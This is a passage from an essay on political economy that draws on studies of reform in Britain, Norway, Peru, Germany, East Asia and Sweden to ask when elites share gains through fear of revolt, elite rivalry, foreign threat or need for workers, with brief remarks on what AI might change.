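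Local conditions might have caused both the riots and the votes for reform. The riots began in Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate their effect, reasoning that it should have affected the vote only through the riots. Estimates made this way, and others that compare similar constituencies, are two to five times larger and could explain the reformers' whole gain. But Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and found that the large estimates come from ignoring how the effect varied between places and with the number of riots. Saiegh concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots got the bill through nor the claim that fear of revolution motivated the voters.

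The smaller estimate is better supported, because nearby riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, and riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference in 1831. But it may partly or wholly reflect reactions to a riot other than fear, such as sympathy with hungry labourers.

The bill had already passed one vote in the House of Commons in March 1831, by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared the members of parliament who voted for and against it. Violent unrest in towns influenced their votes somewhat, but violent unrest in the countryside did not. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more. Self-interest also mattered, especially for members from counties that would gain seats. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without these influences, but almost any influence can be decisive when a bill passes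 by one vote.

The 1832 Reform Act fits the revolt model poorly. The rioters were landless labourers, and the Act did not give them the vote. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, mostly by adding owners and tenants of fairly valuable property. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not work as a commitment, because the rich still set the tax. Grey's reform looks more like an attempt to win the middle class over to the existing order before radical leaders could ally it with the poor.

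The reform of 1867 fits better. It followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. A further reform in 1884 doubled the electorate. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and that the income Gini coefficient for England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, though they warn that income data for the period are not very reliable. Health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions came only between 1906 and 1914, roughly forty years after urban workers got the vote.

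Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution triggered democratic reforms outside Britain too, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

### After the Bolshevik revolution

Fear can bring concessions in countries where the public already votes. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) studied how elites in other countries responded when the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917. In January 1919, Leon Trotsky invited radical parties and unions abroad to Moscow to found the Comintern, an international organisation of revolutionary parties. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat an invitation as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear its workers.

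In a comparison of 87 countries in 1919, the legal working week for industrial workers was about 11 hours shorter in countries with an invitation than in the others. Countries without a legal limit are counted as having a 72-hour week. The gap was 3 hours in 1916, 6 in 1917 and 12 in 1919, and 3 to 5 hours of it remained in 1989. The estimate stays near 11 hours after controlling for constant differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. It falls to 10 after also controlling for the share of the population in the armed forces, which matters because a world war had just ended. Invited countries also covered industrial workers through about 1.5 more welfare programmes than other countries.

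Trotsky presumably invited groups from places where workers were already strong and might have won shorter hours anyway. To check this, Rasmussen and Knutsen repeated the calculation as if the invitations had gone out in earlier years, such as 1909 or 1916, and found no significant effect. The original result is weaker outside Europe, where one of the tests shows no significant effect. These findings all concern laws on hours and insurance. Such laws improve workers' lives, but they don't show whether workers' share of income rose.

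Norway illustrates the mechanism. Norwegian men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, but parliament rejected the eight-hour day in 1909 and again in 1915. Radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918 and brought it into the Comintern in 1919. That year parliament unanimously passed the eight-hour day. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the head of the main employers' federation, who admitted that employers had fought such demands with every means they had and would now have to give up some old principles.

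Parliament also changed the electoral system. The old one had given Labour 18 seats, when a proportional system would have given it 41. Fredrik Stang, a leading Conservative, publicly said the choice was between electoral reform and revolution.

After the early 1920s the danger receded, and whether each concession survived depended on how far along it was. The eight-hour day and proportional representation survived. In 1923 the Conservatives, who had voted every year to continue a commission on public ownership of industry, cut off its funds. Parliament approved a pension scheme that year but never put it into effect. Norwegians got a pension scheme only in 1936, when a Labour prime minister revived the proposal and pushed through a less generous version.

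The promises lapsed when the fear did, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about promises. But the vote alone had not been enough either, since Norwegian workers had it for two decades without getting the eight-hour day, partly because the electoral system wasted many of their votes. Rasmussen and Knutsen link the lasting gap in working hours between countries to the new communist parties, which maintained some of the threat of revolt long after 1919.

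### Sharing without a threat

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) shows how an elite might extend the vote to more people even when nobody threatens the elite. In the paper's example, half the population belongs to the elite and every person has one unit of money. The state can spend all the money on something that benefits everyone, such as clean water and sewers. This would be worth between 2 and 4 units to each person, say 3.

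Two parties compete for votes. If one promises sewers, the other can promise slightly more than 3 units in cash to just under a third of the population. When only the elite votes, that third makes up two-thirds of the voters, so the cash wins and the remaining third of the elite gets nothing. When everyone votes, a third of the population is too few to win, so both parties promise sewers. Elite members who would have missed out on the cash are much better off, and the rest of the elite is no worse off.

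In the fuller model, some members of the elite lose, but a majority can still gain if the public good is valuable enough. Without a public good, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only take a share of the same money.

Nineteenth-century British cities needed this kind of spending. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Epidemics that began in poor districts spread to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, filtered water and paved roads.

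Spending on poor relief that century peaked at 2% of national income in 1820 and was below 1% for most of the remaining decades. Total government spending, excluding wars, did not grow relative to the economy between 1790 and 1890. This fits poorly with the idea that the vote was a way to promise transfers, though workers also gained from schools and the legal right to strike, which poor relief figures don't include. Lizzeri and Persico argue only that reform could have happened without the fear of revolution, not that nobody feared it.

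Party rivalry is a less convincing motive. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli, who had helped defeat a moderate Liberal reform the year before, passed a more radical one. If he hoped the new voters would support his party out of gratitude, he miscalculated. The reform enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and fought over its terms.

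Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), attribute democratisation partly to rivalry between old and new wealth. Industrialisation enriched manufacturers, merchants and professionals while landowners still controlled the state. Ansell and Samuels argue that the newly rich feared a government that could tax or seize their property more than they feared the poor, and wanted a broader vote as protection. This helps explain why democracy often arrived while industry was making incomes more unequal. But people who want to protect their property don't necessarily want to share it, so the newly rich could gain power without raising anyone else's income.

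### Rulers against landowners

Land reform is a harder test of whether elections are the main route to redistribution, because it takes property from one part of the elite. Albertus, in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), found that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies.

In *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of that book, Albertus tests two main conditions for land reform, that rulers have split from landowners and that few institutions can block reform. Elected governments usually fail the second condition, because landowners can use legislatures and courts to delay or weaken a reform. An autocrat who came to power without landowners' help can ignore these obstacles and has good reason to redistribute land, since landowners can fund the next coup. Pressure from the rural poor makes redistribution more likely. A foreign threat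 also helped drive the land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan around 1950.

Taking land from large owners does not guarantee that poor people get it. According to *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform*, an autocrat's reform is more likely to make land ownership more unequal where it is already very unequal. The ruler gives the people who farm the land unequal plots and uses other land to even out holdings within the elite. Autocrats shape their reforms differently when they mainly want to head off a democratic challenge, according to *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022).

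### Peru after 1968

General Juan Velasco Alvarado took power in Peru in a coup in October 1968 and began a land reform the next year. Without pressure from elections, his government broke up the large coastal sugar estates and highland haciendas and gave most of the land to cooperatives.

Albertus's article *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015) traces the reform to the army's quarrel with the landed families. The families had long interfered with the army's budget and training and had called on it to overthrow governments they disliked. They had also used their newspapers and export businesses to pressure military rulers who disobeyed them. Velasco and his successor, Francisco Morales Bermúdez, wanted to "break the back of the oligarchy" so that it could not do this again.

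Fear of revolt played some part in the reform. Peasants had occupied estates in the early 1960s, and the army had fought a small guerrilla rising in 1965, so officers had seen what rural poverty could lead to. But they had defeated the guerrillas easily, and the reform gave the most to permanent workers on the expropriated estates, while seasonal labourers and many highland communities got little. If fear had been the main motive, the reform should have concentrated on the people most likely to rebel. The pattern is easier to explain if the main purpose was to ruin the landowners.

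Many of the reform's cooperatives failed and their members divided up the land in the 1980s, but the old estates did not return.

### Bismarck's social insurance

Otto von Bismarck's Germany introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. From 1878 to 1890 it also banned socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers. Bismarck was open about wanting to tie workers to the state and draw them away from the socialists, which makes the insurance laws one of the clearest cases of a concession made out of fear.

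Acemoglu and Robinson use Germany to support their surprising result that frequent threats of revolt can make elites less likely to extend the vote. Germany had the best-organised workers in Europe and got a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France, whose workers' movements were weaker, extended the vote. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers, and Prussia weighted votes in its own elections by taxes paid.

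Bismarck acted earlier than the elite in the model, which waits until a revolt is already possible. In 1881, two years before the first insurance law, the socialists won only about 6% of the vote, and the ban kept them from organising openly. He was acting against a movement he expected to grow.

Rivalry within the elite explains less here. Large landowners and heavy industry had united behind tariffs in 1879, and neither wanted to bring workers into government. But Bismarck had opponents among the liberals, who disliked state involvement in insurance, and he may have hoped to win workers from them too.

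The concession was also cheap. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for health insurance and half of those for pensions, which began at the age of 70. Insurance protected families from ruin, so they gained in the weak sense of sharing. There is less evidence of sharing in the strong sense, since the richest 5% of Germans increased their share of income from 28% in the 1870s to 32% in the 1890s. The concession did not win workers' loyalty either, as the socialist vote rose from about 20% in 1890 to 35% in 1912.

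### El Salvador in 1932

El Salvador exported little besides coffee, and a small group of families owned much of the land that grew it. When the price collapsed after 1929, wages and employment fell. The army overthrew an elected president in December 1931 and put General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez in his place. On 22 January 1932 thousands of peasants in the west, many of them Indigenous, attacked towns and estates, mostly with machetes. The government had already discovered the plan and arrested Farabundo Martí and other communist organisers.

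The rebels killed perhaps a hundred people. The army retook the towns within days. Soldiers and landowners' militias then killed at least 10,000 people, by some estimates 30,000 or more, most of whom had taken no part in the revolt. The survivors got only a small programme of land and housing. Officers ran the government for most of the next five decades while the coffee families kept their estates. A large land reform came only in 1980, as the country slid into civil war.

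Under the simple inequality, this country should have made concessions. It was very unequal, and a quick uprising would have left the coffee trees standing, so *θ* was probably well above *d*. But the peasants' chance of beating an army with machine guns was far below the 60% they would have needed in the earlier example. It is hard to know why they rose anyway. They may have misjudged their strength, as Khan expects groups to do before a conflict, or had too little left to lose.

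In the earlier example, the vote costs the rich 30 a year. An elite that can reliably put down every revolt for 10 a year would rather pay for soldiers, and technology that makes force cheaper, as AI might, would strengthen that preference. In El Salvador, landowners had money and the army had guns, so they needed each other. The uprising drew them closer together, and no faction had a reason to take up the peasants' cause.

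### When each explanation holds

Elites who fear revolt tend to share gains when potential rebels have a fair chance of winning and repression would hurt the elite more than concessions would. Norway in 1919 fits this pattern reasonably well. Its workers had a large party and unions, neighbouring countries had just seen revolutions, and an eight-hour day was affordable. Fear of revolt most helps groups that are already organised, and it tends to win them what they have been asking for. Concessions not written into law before the fear passes are likely to disappear.

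Rivalry leads to sharing when one elite faction can act without the consent of the faction that loses, and either gains from the public's support or wants something the public also needs. Velasco could act because he had closed the congress. British townspeople wanted sewers and could not get them from politicians who relied on patronage. Public need doesn't determine who benefits in either case, so the gains can be large and still miss the poorest, as they did in rural Peru.

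Fear of revolt and rivalry among elites often work together, and when they do, we cannot tell from the evidence how much each contributed. In Britain in 1831, unrest strengthened a Whig party that had wanted reform for years and had just taken office, whereas El Salvador had no such party when rebels rose up in 1932.

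## Foreign danger and mass war

Rulers who can put down any revolt at home may still need their people's help against a foreign enemy. South Korea and Taiwan both faced communist armies around 1950, and their governments turned a large share of tenant farmers into owners. Democracies that drafted millions of men in the world wars taxed the rich at rates few politicians had considered in 1913. If foreign danger makes elites share, governments that see AI as a contest between nations might have a reason to spread its gains at home. Whether they do depends largely on what the danger makes them need, and from whom.

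### Three pressures at once

Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, ask why South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built developmental states while Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines did not. In a developmental state, expert officials work with organised industry, under open rules, to raise what the country can produce. Rulers in the first three places faced three pressures at once. Serious unrest forced them to win over a broad coalition, a foreign enemy might attack, and they had no major export commodity to pay for peace at home. Doner and his co-authors call this combination systemic vulnerability.

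A ruler who is free of any one of these pressures can manage the others without making people more productive. A ruler with oil can pay off both farmers and soldiers. One with no foreign enemy can spend the army's budget on supporters, and one whose population is unlikely to revolt can take more from it to pay for the army. Rulers who have none of these options must raise national income, so they prefer benefits that also make people more productive, such as schooling or land of their own.

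All three governments had reason to be afraid. South Korean tenants had watched the communist North give land away in 1946. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing China to Mao Zedong. Their troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese two years earlier while crushing an uprising. When Singapore separated from Malaysia in 1965, it faced a low-level conflict with Indonesia, high unemployment and militant unions.

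Their economies moved from rural development and import-replacing industry to labour-intensive exports, and then to more sophisticated products. By the last stage, they faced cheaper competitors abroad. Cutting wages would have been the easy response, but Doner and colleagues argue that rulers feared the backlash and raised productivity instead.

The argument rests on seven countries, and the three pressures appear together in every success, so the comparison cannot show whether all three were needed. The argument also explains why states became capable, but a capable state does not necessarily share much.

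### Land, schools and flats

A 1948 household survey in Taiwan found that tenants paid an average of 56.8% of their crop in rent. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang 2024) describes a reform in three steps. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5% of the yield and required written leases of at least six years. From 1951 it sold public land, mostly taken from Japanese owners, for 2.5 times the annual harvest, paid over ten years. In 1953 it broke up private holdings above roughly 3 hectares of average paddy land and sold them to the tenants who farmed them.

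Before the rent cap, a tenant paying the average rent kept 43.2% of the crop. The cap raised that to 62.5%, or 45% more grain from the same harvest. Families who bought public land paid about 25% of a harvest each year, before interest, and owned the land once they finished paying. The two sales programmes transferred 215,231 hectares, or 24% of Taiwan's arable land. Tenants fell from 36.3% to 21.5% of farm households, and in the median township the share of households that fully owned their land doubled from 32% to 64%. Landlords received bonds and shares in state companies, both undervalued.

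South Korean tenants also paid heavy rents, which Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* puts at 55% to 60% of the crop. Under a law of 1949, revised in 1950, the government bought land from owners at prices it imposed and sold it below the market rate, according to K-Developedia, a South Korean archive of development policy. Buyers paid 30% of a normal harvest each year for five years, though a wartime land tax took back part of their gain. Landlords received bonds that inflation soon made almost worthless.

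The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state research body, describes South Korea's land reform law as a bargain between liberal reformers and conservatives who delayed and weakened it. KDI says the government's programme covered only 19% of farmland, but many landlords sold privately to avoid a forced sale. Tenants farmed about two-thirds of the land in 1945 and less than a tenth by the early 1950s.

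Schooling spread at about the same time, and nearly all South Korean children attended primary school by 1960. Land reform and schooling may have reinforced each other. *Tenancy, Land Redistribution, and Economic Growth*, a study of Korea from 1920 to 1960, found that secondary enrolment rose more in areas where more farmers became owners, though these areas may have differed in other ways.

Singapore had little farmland to distribute, so it built housing. The share of its people living in public flats rose from 9% in 1960 to about 80% in the mid-1980s. The state bought much of the land cheaply under a compulsory purchase law, and most residents could buy their flats with their compulsory retirement savings.

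Taiwan's land reform probably contributed less to its economic take-off than some historians have claimed. Rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961, but Kim and Wang estimate that the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of that rise. Breaking up private estates did not raise yields. It may have left some farms too small to support a family, and it pushed women into factory work. These findings matter less for the division of income than for growth, because lower rents gave tenants more of the grain whatever happened to yields.

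Household surveys suggest that Taiwan shared its growth in the strong sense for a time. Its Gini coefficient fell from 0.32 in 1964 to 0.28 in 1980, and the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's fell from 5.3 to 4.2. South Korea's record is more mixed. A database at the University of Sussex gives Gini estimates of 0.28 to 0.35 for urban households in 1964, depending on the method. The national coefficient rose from about 0.34 in 1965 to 0.39 in 1976, during a drive to build heavy industry, then fell back by the late 1980s. Most households still became much better off. Neither government redistributed much through taxes and transfers in these decades, so the equality came largely from the property and education families had before the fastest growth began.

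### Promises to investors and to the public

Investors knew that a government that could seize a landlord's estate could also seize a factory. Campos and Root (1996) argue in *The Key to the Asian Miracle* that East Asian rulers had to convince investors that the state would not take their profits, and convince ordinary people that they would later be rewarded for their sacrifices.

Many governments gave investors what Campos and Root call deliberation councils, where officials discussed policy with business representatives. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, personally chaired monthly meetings on exports. A minister who agreed to a rule in front of a whole industry and then broke it to benefit one firm risked losing the cooperation of the others. Campos and Root write that the public got land reform, worker cooperatives and schools. Land reform gave farmers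 title deeds, so they did not have to trust a yearly promise of payments.

Workers had less say than businesses. Singapore gave unions seats on a National Wages Council in 1972, but only after it had broken the independent ones. In February 1963 police arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians and union organisers, and a 1968 law removed hiring, dismissal and transfers from collective bargaining. Singapore had 116 strikes in 1961 and none in 1969.

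Park dissolved South Korea's unions, rebuilt them under the supervision of his intelligence agency, and in 1971 suspended the rights to bargain and strike. Real wages in manufacturing still roughly doubled in the 1970s. In Taiwan, martial law banned strikes from 1949 to 1987. During the White Terror, the regime imprisoned or executed 140,000 people it suspected of opposing it or sympathising with the communists, according to *Taiwan's development miracle* (2022).

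In Kelsall's terms, the social foundation of these settlements included farmers but not independent unions. Repression also makes it harder to tell why rulers gave land to farmers. They had enough force to jail 140,000 people, so they probably wanted something from farmers that force could not easily get, such as food deliveries, loyal conscripts and informants against communist infiltration. *Redistributing Power* (Luo, 2025) studies Taiwan's reform as a way for the regime to co-opt rural society.

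### Threatened states that shared little

Pakistan met the three conditions about as well as South Korea did. It fought India in 1948 and again in 1965, unrest in its eastern half led to secession in 1971, and it had no oil wealth. Yet its land reform of 1959 let each owner keep 500 irrigated acres, about 200 hectares, while South Korea's limit was 3 hectares. In 1968 the government's chief economist, Mahbub ul Haq, said that 22 families controlled two-thirds of the country's industrial assets. Only about a fifth of the population could read in 1972. Landlords were important supporters of Pakistan's governments, and the army recruited volunteers from a few districts, so the country's rulers could prepare for war without winning over most peasants.

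South Vietnam was in even greater danger. Its first land reform, in 1956, let owners keep 100 hectares and left most tenants as tenants, even though the communists were promising them land. American aid paid for much of the government, as oil revenue might have. A far more generous law in 1970 transferred about a million hectares in a few years, but it came too late to save the state, which fell to the North's army in 1975. South Korea and Taiwan also received a great deal of American aid, which fits poorly with the argument of Doner and colleagues. But Washington began to cut that aid in the late 1950s, and some of its advisers pressed hard for land reform.

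The Nationalists may be the best test of whether threat alone explains reform. In 1930, when they governed China, they passed a law capping rents at 37.5% of the main crop, the same figure they later used in Taiwan. They barely enforced it, despite a communist rebellion and then a Japanese invasion, because they relied on landlords to run the countryside. In Taiwan the landlords were local people with little influence over a party that had arrived from the mainland. The danger was similar in both places, but the party could do without the landlords only in Taiwan. This resembles Velasco's position in Peru more than a simple response to threat.

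Other countries shared growth without facing all three pressures. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) lists Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand among eight East Asian economies that were unusually successful at sharing growth between 1965 and 1990. Malaysia had riots but also tin, rubber and oil. Its Gini coefficient fell from 0.51 in 1970 to about 0.44 in 1990. Indonesia cut poverty sharply and built more than 61,000 primary schools in the 1970s, largely with oil money. Thailand is a weaker example because poverty fell but inequality rose.

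The Philippines fits the theory better. By April 1977 its government claimed to have issued preliminary land certificates to 234,658 tenants, but fewer than half of the certificates had reached farmers. *The Political Consequences of Land Reform in Southeast Asia* puts the real number at no more than 125,000, a quarter of the announced goal.

Foreign danger is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing. It seems to have led to sharing where rulers needed the cooperation of many people and did not depend on those who would lose from sharing. South Korea and Taiwan each kept about 600,000 men under arms in 1960, roughly 2.4% of South Korea's population and more than 5% of Taiwan's.

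### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Mass armies changed taxation in richer countries too. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates from 1800 to 2013 for 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. They count a country as mobilised for mass war when it is fighting another state and has at least 2% of its own population in the armed forces, according to the description of their project in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*.

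In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the others it rose from 10% to 17%. Across the whole period, Scheve and Stasavage find that the top rate was about 17 points higher in the five years after a mass war when they compare each country with its own history, and 15 points higher when they control for its previous rate. Neither giving all men the vote nor high inequality had a detectable effect on the top rate. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, which covers inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, reaches the same result for war and for the vote.

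The vote may still have mattered during a war. In the first type of comparison, mass war raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in other countries. In the second type, the increases were 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Governments also raised taxes on everyone else in wartime, but by much less. British figures for 1913 to 1941 show the share of income that a household paid in all taxes.

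| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

At first this money paid for shells and ships. Households gained more directly after 1945, when the demand for equal sacrifice began to shape spending as well as taxes. The United States paid for more than two million veterans to attend college, and Britain founded its National Health Service.

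### Fairness or bargaining power

Scheve and Stasavage attribute the tax rises to what voters thought was fair. Their chapter *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* distinguishes three arguments. Under equal treatment, everyone should pay the same rate. Under ability to pay, the rich should pay a higher rate because a pound means less to them. Under the compensatory argument, the rich should pay more because the state has favoured them in some other way. Mass war made this last argument unusually strong, since governments conscripted men but not wealth, and factory owners profited from military orders.

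The sequence of events in Canada supports this argument. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill. In the British parliament, compensatory arguments rose from less than 6% of the fairness arguments about income tax before the war to 62% during it.

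In *Taxation as Compensation*, the law professor Daniel Hemel doubts that appeals to wartime sacrifice explain high taxes on the rich. If young men risk their lives, fairness would seem to demand more from everyone who stays at home, including clerks and shopkeepers, not only the rich. Nor does sacrifice explain why the American top rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War and fell to 70% just as troops were leaving for Vietnam. Hemel suggests that the poor and the middle class won because they supplied the soldiers the state was short of. Armies that moved by rail and fought with infantry needed millions of young men, who could demand a lot in return.

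On this view, the need for people makes elites pay, and the language of fairness comes afterwards. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, also treat wartime taxation as a conflict between classes. They studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, points out that comparisons of whole countries cannot settle the matter because they cannot isolate why taxes rose. The Canadian episode fits both the need and the fairness explanations, since conscription created a shortage of willing men and a grievance in the same month.

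Neither account explains well why high rates lasted so long. Juliana Londoño Vélez also attributes progressive taxation to mass war and finds that the effect outlasts the fighting, according to an abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015). Governments probably kept the rates at first out of habit and to pay off war debts. Top rates then fell in the later twentieth century even as total tax revenue rose to an average of 43% of national income.

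### Competition over AI

A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival in AI needs chips, electricity, a great deal of capital and a small number of specialists, but not a mass army. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of the population, a fifth of the share that Scheve and Stasavage use to define a mass war. If Hemel is right, the people who supply what is scarce, here AI owners and leading engineers, can demand more in return. Officials who think that any delay helps a rival will find it hard to refuse them cheap power, quick permits or low taxes.

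In South Korea, by contrast, business depended on the state. Park's government took control of the banks in 1961, so exporters needed its approval to borrow. AI developers raise most of their money from private investors, so a finance ministry has much less to threaten them with.

The fairness account leaves more room for sharing. According to EuropeNow's review of *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage think compensatory arguments could win moderate tax increases without a war if campaigners can show that state action created the inequity. A government that subsidises AI companies or shields them from competition for national security reasons would give campaigners such an argument, particularly if households face higher electricity bills as a result. Canada set a precedent in 1916 by taxing war profits, a year before it introduced an income tax. But the argument justifies taxing the firms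 that the state favoured, and Khan's reasoning suggests that owners will resist a tax aimed at a few of them more fiercely than a general one.

A war might still require mass service. Scheve told Stanford News, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that drones and professional soldiers were likely to replace mass armies. Ukraine has since fought with enormous numbers of drones and still mobilised close to 900,000 people, more than 2% of its population. In December 2024 it raised its military levy from 1.5% to 5% of income, a flat rate for high and low earners. Ukraine had suspended elections under martial law, so the people it drafted had fewer ways to demand more from the rich. It also relied heavily on foreign aid, so the government had less need of the rich's money.

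Rivalry could also encourage sharing if it made the public more useful to the state. South Korea's rulers benefited from mass schooling because their export factories needed hundreds of thousands of literate workers. An AI industry may need far fewer people.

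## When owners need workers

British employers needed far more workers in 1840 than in 1780 but paid them only slightly more. Output per worker rose by 46% over that period and real wages by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. Needing workers was evidently not enough to make owners share the gains, and the change at mid-century helps to show what else it takes.

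### What ended the pause

Allen's figures, in growth per year, show wages falling furthest behind between 1800 and 1830.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine made workers more productive, but only with more capital. Mills needed machines, and the people who moved there to work needed houses and roads. Hiring more people could do little to make up for a lack of capital. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810, which means that when labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms used only about 2% more capital per worker.

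Capital was scarce, so its owners collected most of the gain. The profit rate rose from around 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%.

The profits then paid for the missing capital. Working families saved almost nothing on average, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Investment grew from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Population growth had delayed the rise in wages, because owners had to equip each new worker. When Allen reruns his model without population growth, wages lag only a little behind output. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

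In this account, owners saved and invested for their own benefit, and workers gained without anyone having to make a concession, because the new machines could not run without workers. AI may remove that condition.

Other economic historians doubt that owners took a larger share of income. Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more than capitalists, though Allen replies that even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share changed little. Wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured in the goods workers made, but not in the goods they bought. On that view, much of the lag in real wages came from consumer prices, and households still gained little from decades of growth.

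Allen's model also leaves out the law, which affected how much workers gained when employers needed them. Until 1875 an English worker who quit before a contract ended could go to prison. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that prosecutions rose with demand for textiles, iron and coal. Employers short of workers could use the courts to keep them instead of paying more. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose faster in the counties where employers had prosecuted most. So some of workers' gains after 1875 probably came from the freedom to quit.

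### Sweden's agreement of 1938

Swedish employers learned early that they could not easily do without organised workers. In 1905 the engineering firms accepted minimum wages and the right to join a union, but kept the right to hire whomever they liked. They then used Heros, a secret employment bureau, to look for non-socialist workers. The scheme failed within a couple of years because the workers they most wanted belonged to socialist unions. Kjellberg (2017), in *Self-regulation versus State Regulation in Swedish Industrial Relations*, concludes that the signed agreement alone did not secure union rights, which depended on the unions' capacity to defend them and on how much employers wanted to hire their members.

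Swedish workers could also emigrate, and more than a million Swedes did between the mid-nineteenth century and 1930, mostly to the United States. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2019) found that places that lost more people to America later had larger labour movements, more strikers and higher welfare spending. Being able to emigrate seems to have given more power to the workers who stayed.

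By the early 1930s Sweden was losing more days to labour conflicts than any other country in Europe, according to Sveriges Ingenjörer's *The Swedish Model* (2018). Conservatives and liberals wanted laws to restrict strikes. In 1936 the Social Democratic government invited the employers' confederation (SAF) and the confederation of blue-collar unions (LO) to talks about new rules. SAF declined and offered to negotiate with LO alone. LO accepted, to the government's dismay. The government had no majority, so LO feared that parliament would turn any bill into a law against unions, according to Elvander's *Industriavtalet och Saltsjöbadsavtalet* (2002). SAF wanted to avoid legislation so that it could keep the sympathy lockout, in which firms outside a dispute shut out their own workers and so turn a small conflict into a large one.

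The two confederations signed an agreement in December 1938 at Saltsjöbaden, a resort near Stockholm. It had four main terms:

- Disputes over existing agreements and other local matters went first to local talks and then to the national union and employers' association. Only after that could they reach the Labour Court or a joint council of three members from each side.
- Employers had to give a week's notice before laying off anyone with a year's service, and consult the union if it asked. Among equally able workers, they were to consider length of service and the number of dependants.
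- Neither side could use strikes, boycotts or lockouts against neutral outsiders. Strikebreakers did not count as neutral.
- The council would recommend ways to settle conflicts that threatened vital services.

Employers still did not have to give a reason for dismissing anyone. *Critique of the Saltsjöbaden Agreement* (Kempe, 1939), a hostile pamphlet by a Swedish communist, points out that firms could give shorter notice if they had not foreseen the fall in work, and that the firms themselves would judge what they had foreseen. Kempe also complains that farm workers could hardly strike, since milking and harvesting counted as essential work. Elvander views the layoff rules more favourably, and they mattered more over time, with the two sides strengthening them in 1964.

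The agreement did not mention wages. The historian Klas Åmark describes an unwritten understanding behind it, a kind of secret protocol. Under this understanding, the state would stay out of wage-setting. Employers would close their strikebreaking organisations and negotiate over everything important. In return, LO would keep communists and syndicalists from gaining power in the unions and would not use its influence with the Social Democrats to impose laws on employers. This was an elite bargain, but the union leaders belonged to the elite only because they could call hundreds of thousands of workers out on strike or keep them at work.

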